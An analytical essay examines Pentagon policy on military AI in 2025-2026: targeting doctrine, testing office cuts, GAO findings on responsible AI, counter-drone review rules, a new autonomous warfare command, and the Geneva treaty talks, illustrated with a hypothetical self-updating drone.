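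The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September and the 120-day deadline on 3 October. It is unclear whether the new directive exists. News coverage does not seem to mention one, but that is fairly weak evidence that there isn't one, because the Pentagon had already revised another important document that year without telling the public. This was its doctrine on how American forces choose targets, and Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the department approved the new version in April. The doctrine describes current practice, in which a human initiates actions, and future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The public can still read only the 2018 edition.

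Bloomberg's account also shows that the doctrine is far from being a rule. The doctrine warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and says the military needs unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may well describe current practice, but the doctrine is about the future. Neither statement would help a commander determine whether last week's test of a drone is still valid this week.

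Under the June memorandum, as Mondaq summarises it, contracts must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system on which the agencies rely. This would partly address Wei and Shu's worry that a supplier can alter a military's model through updates. If the army controls every update to Drone B, it also knows when to retest. But the same clause would stop a company from remotely disabling a version that it had just found to bomb tractors. The company would have to warn the army and rely on it to act.

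The memorandum also affects who sets limits on the military's use of AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted its contract to rule out use in fully autonomous weapons. According to AP, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, and the dispute went to court. The June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that persistently act against its policies. Without limits set by companies, the Pentagon has to rely more on its own tests and reviews.

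### Fewer testers

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut from 94 people to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. Congress created the office in 1983 to judge, independently of the people who buy and build weapons, whether those weapons work under realistic conditions. Hegseth argued that much of its work duplicated what others already did, and expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year.

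Some of the work was probably duplicated, and the armed services still have their own testers. But duplication is useful when the first testers answer to the people who want the weapon. For Drone B, a smaller office could still check the procedure for weekly releases and repeat a few of the tests. It would struggle to do much more if dozens of weapons changed every week.

The Pentagon's weapons testing had problems before the cuts. In 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed how the Pentagon tests weapons. In *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a speaker for the review describes problems that have lasted through many administrations over 35 years. It would be unfair to blame the present administration for all of them, but removing half the testing office seems unlikely to fix them.

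### Ten projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines whether the Pentagon follows its own guidance on what it calls responsible AI. The guidance includes six tenets from 2021 on matters such as oversight and testing. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal department instruction.

By February 2026 the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI. GAO selected ten of them, including automatic target recognition, and surveyed the part of the department behind each. NPR's account of the answers, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, gives these counts:

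- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

The first number is probably the least worrying, although it sounds the worst, because a team that looks for risks will usually find some. The other four projects may be safe, or nobody may have checked them for risks.

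The third number is harder to excuse. Czyz pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage, so a few of these officials may not have planned that far ahead. That might be tolerable for a while with a frozen system, but Drone B's recording has to be designed in before it flies. Analysts would need the footage to learn that a new version had started to attack farm vehicles.

GAO's survey shows that the people running a military AI project sometimes cannot say whether anyone will monitor it in use. Monitoring is harder for a system that keeps learning than for a frozen one, but the survey wasn't specifically about learning weapons, so it can't show whether any of the ten projects retrains its model after release. Ten projects are also too few to say much about the other 368. Even if GAO had picked them at random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would fit a true share anywhere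 between about 7 and 65 per cent.

### The office that was supposed to help

In 2022 the Pentagon listed 64 pieces of work that would put its principles into practice, including tools, training and procedures. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports GAO's finding that 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. The division responsible for helping the rest of the department had filled 3 of its 10 posts. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to hire more people while their office was being reorganised.

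That reorganisation also moved the office down a level. Until August 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who leads the Pentagon's work on AI, reported to the deputy secretary. The officer now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose job includes developing new technology. This may make cooperation with engineers easier, but it also means that the people who write the guidance on responsible AI work in an organisation that has an interest in seeing its inventions used.

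The Pentagon's Responsible AI Council, where different parts of the department could compare their problems, stopped meeting in late 2024 and didn't resume until August 2025. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had run into difficulties in that period which more collaboration could have eased. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* mentions inconsistent readings of the guidance among the problems the council is meant to resolve. Such inconsistencies could decide what happens to Drone B. If the army treats each retrained recogniser as a new version that needs testing, and the navy treats it as routine maintenance, somebody has to notice the difference and settle it.

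The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, but the report had come out only eight days earlier.

### Ten days for the lawyers

The clearest recent example of how the Pentagon handles repeated reviews concerns weapons that shoot down drones. Hegseth signed a memorandum on them in late September 2026 and a corrected copy dated 5 November. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the department's announcement, which includes these rules:

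- Lawyers should generally finish a required legal review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and share it with other parts of the department.
- The services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Officials should reuse earlier approvals and test data for comparable decisions, and may give temporary or conditional approval when tests support a low or manageable risk.
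- An official who denies a request must record the reason. If an official takes more than 30 days to act, the person who made the request will notify Hegseth's office.

Much of this is sensible. Repeating a safety review of an identical weapon wastes time that reviewers could spend on a changed one. The 10 days start only when the lawyers have the information they need, so in principle a lawyer could refuse to start the review period until the tractor test results arrive. Temporary approval also suits a weapon that changes, because somebody must review the weapon again when the approval expires.

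How the rule on safety reviews applies to Drone B would depend on the meaning of "configuration". If it covers the recogniser's weights, every weekly version is a new configuration and the ban on repeat reviews never applies. If it covers only the airframe, the bomb and the name of the software, a new recogniser needs another safety review only when somebody shows that it is a material change and creates a new risk. Suppose an update raises the share of farm vehicles that the drone attacks from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. An officer in a hurry could argue that the risk is not new because everybody already knew the drone might mistake a tractor for a tank. The risk would be fifty times larger but not obviously new. Adding "or increases a known risk" to the rule would close this gap.

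A ten-day review would also be too slow for Drone B if lawyers had to examine every version. They would finish reviewing version 31 three days after version 32 had replaced it. A change plan like those the FDA uses would fit the deadline much better.

The incentives worry me less than they might worry a lawyer in the

 department, who has to work under them. Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports. A lawyer who asks for another week of tests must therefore leave a written mark against the request, while the announcement describes no matching "risk of action" for a lawyer who approves too soon. On the other hand, written reasons for a refusal are useful evidence. If a superior overruled a lawyer who had asked for tractor tests, the driver's family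 would want that document more than almost any other.

The corrected copy also removed a deputy general counsel's role in coordinating reviews before fielding. Completed legal reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force. The Pentagon did not explain the change to Vincent.

### A new command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November with the timetable. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach its first working stage by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs legislation,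 but according to the memo, Hegseth is expected to be able to delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

A single command could make Drone B easier to audit by keeping one archive of versions, one sealed set of test pictures and one list of who had released what. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* notes that the September software rule already requires some of these records, and a single command could apply the rule consistently. The memo also asks the services for career fields in robotics, which might produce operators who stay with a weapon long enough to learn how its versions differ.

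But the command's mission includes building unmanned weapons rapidly and adapting them in use, and none of the milestones Vincent lists covers testing or legal review. If the same commander sets the pace of updates and decides whether each one is safe, he or she will be under pressure from the start to approve them. Congress could reduce that pressure by giving the release decision, or at least the sealed pictures, to someone outside the command.

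### The case for speed

Hegseth made the argument most plainly in January 2026, when he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He complained of staffing and committee cycles that take months or years, and the complaint has some basis. GAO found that the expected time to deliver a first usable capability averaged about 12 years across 79 major weapons programmes. A drone that took 12 years to arrive would face enemy camouflage that was missing from its training images. The targeting doctrine also says that the speed of future war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

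Delaying an update can also kill civilians. Suppose the current version of Drone B attacks 4 in 1,000 of the farm vehicles it flies over, an update would cut that to 1 in 1,000, and the fleet flies over 500 farm vehicles a day. During a 10-day review, the old version would fly over 5,000 farm vehicles and wrongly attack about 20 of them, compared with about 5 for the updated version.

If the update is bad and attacks 1 in 20, skipping the review leads to about 250 wrongful attacks in those 10 days instead of 20. The review prevents more wrongful attacks than it causes if more than about 6 per cent of updates are this bad, assuming that it always catches a bad update and that the army would otherwise notice after 10 days. Nobody outside the armed forces seems to know the real share. Armies also rarely have to choose between a 10-day review and no check at all, because tests on stored pictures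 take only minutes.

### The case against

Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". Good testing shows soldiers where a system works, so they can use it with confidence. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy is also based on the idea that trust in AI speeds up its adoption. On this view, the empty posts slow the military down, and Hegseth is partly wrong to contrast speed with caution.

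A test that catches a bad version helps the army as well as the farmer, but some checks mainly protect civilians and take up the army's time. An army fighting for survival may decide that it cannot spare the two days of filming in the plan for Drone B. It should then record who made that decision and what they knew about the risk, and not pretend that the check was useless.

Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote on 21 September that recent events had increased their concern that agencies were putting faster adoption ahead of effective governance. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, said at a hearing in May 2025 that the department often lacks clarity about who is responsible for what. Bacon's criticism may be the more serious one for legal accountability, because if four offices each thought that another had approved the release, the driver's family could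 have nobody to question even though the army had run every test.

AP reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets, but only if people are confident that it will use violence only where they intend. He did not say how they would gain that confidence.

### The talks in Geneva

International rules could in theory make every army retest weapons that have changed, but the principles that states agreed on in 2019 are not binding and set no point at which retesting is required. Since 2017 a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The states agreed on eleven guiding principles. One repeats the duty to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful, and another makes risk assessment part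 of design, development, testing and deployment.

Under its latest mandate, the group is to formulate elements of an instrument in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so a single government can block a duty to retest, and governments that want fast updates have a reason to do so. A general promise to test weapons throughout their lives would change little for Drone B, since most armies could already claim to do that. A rule would have more effect if it required armies to compare each new version with the last approved one and record the result, and if it named who must stop the release when mistakes increase.
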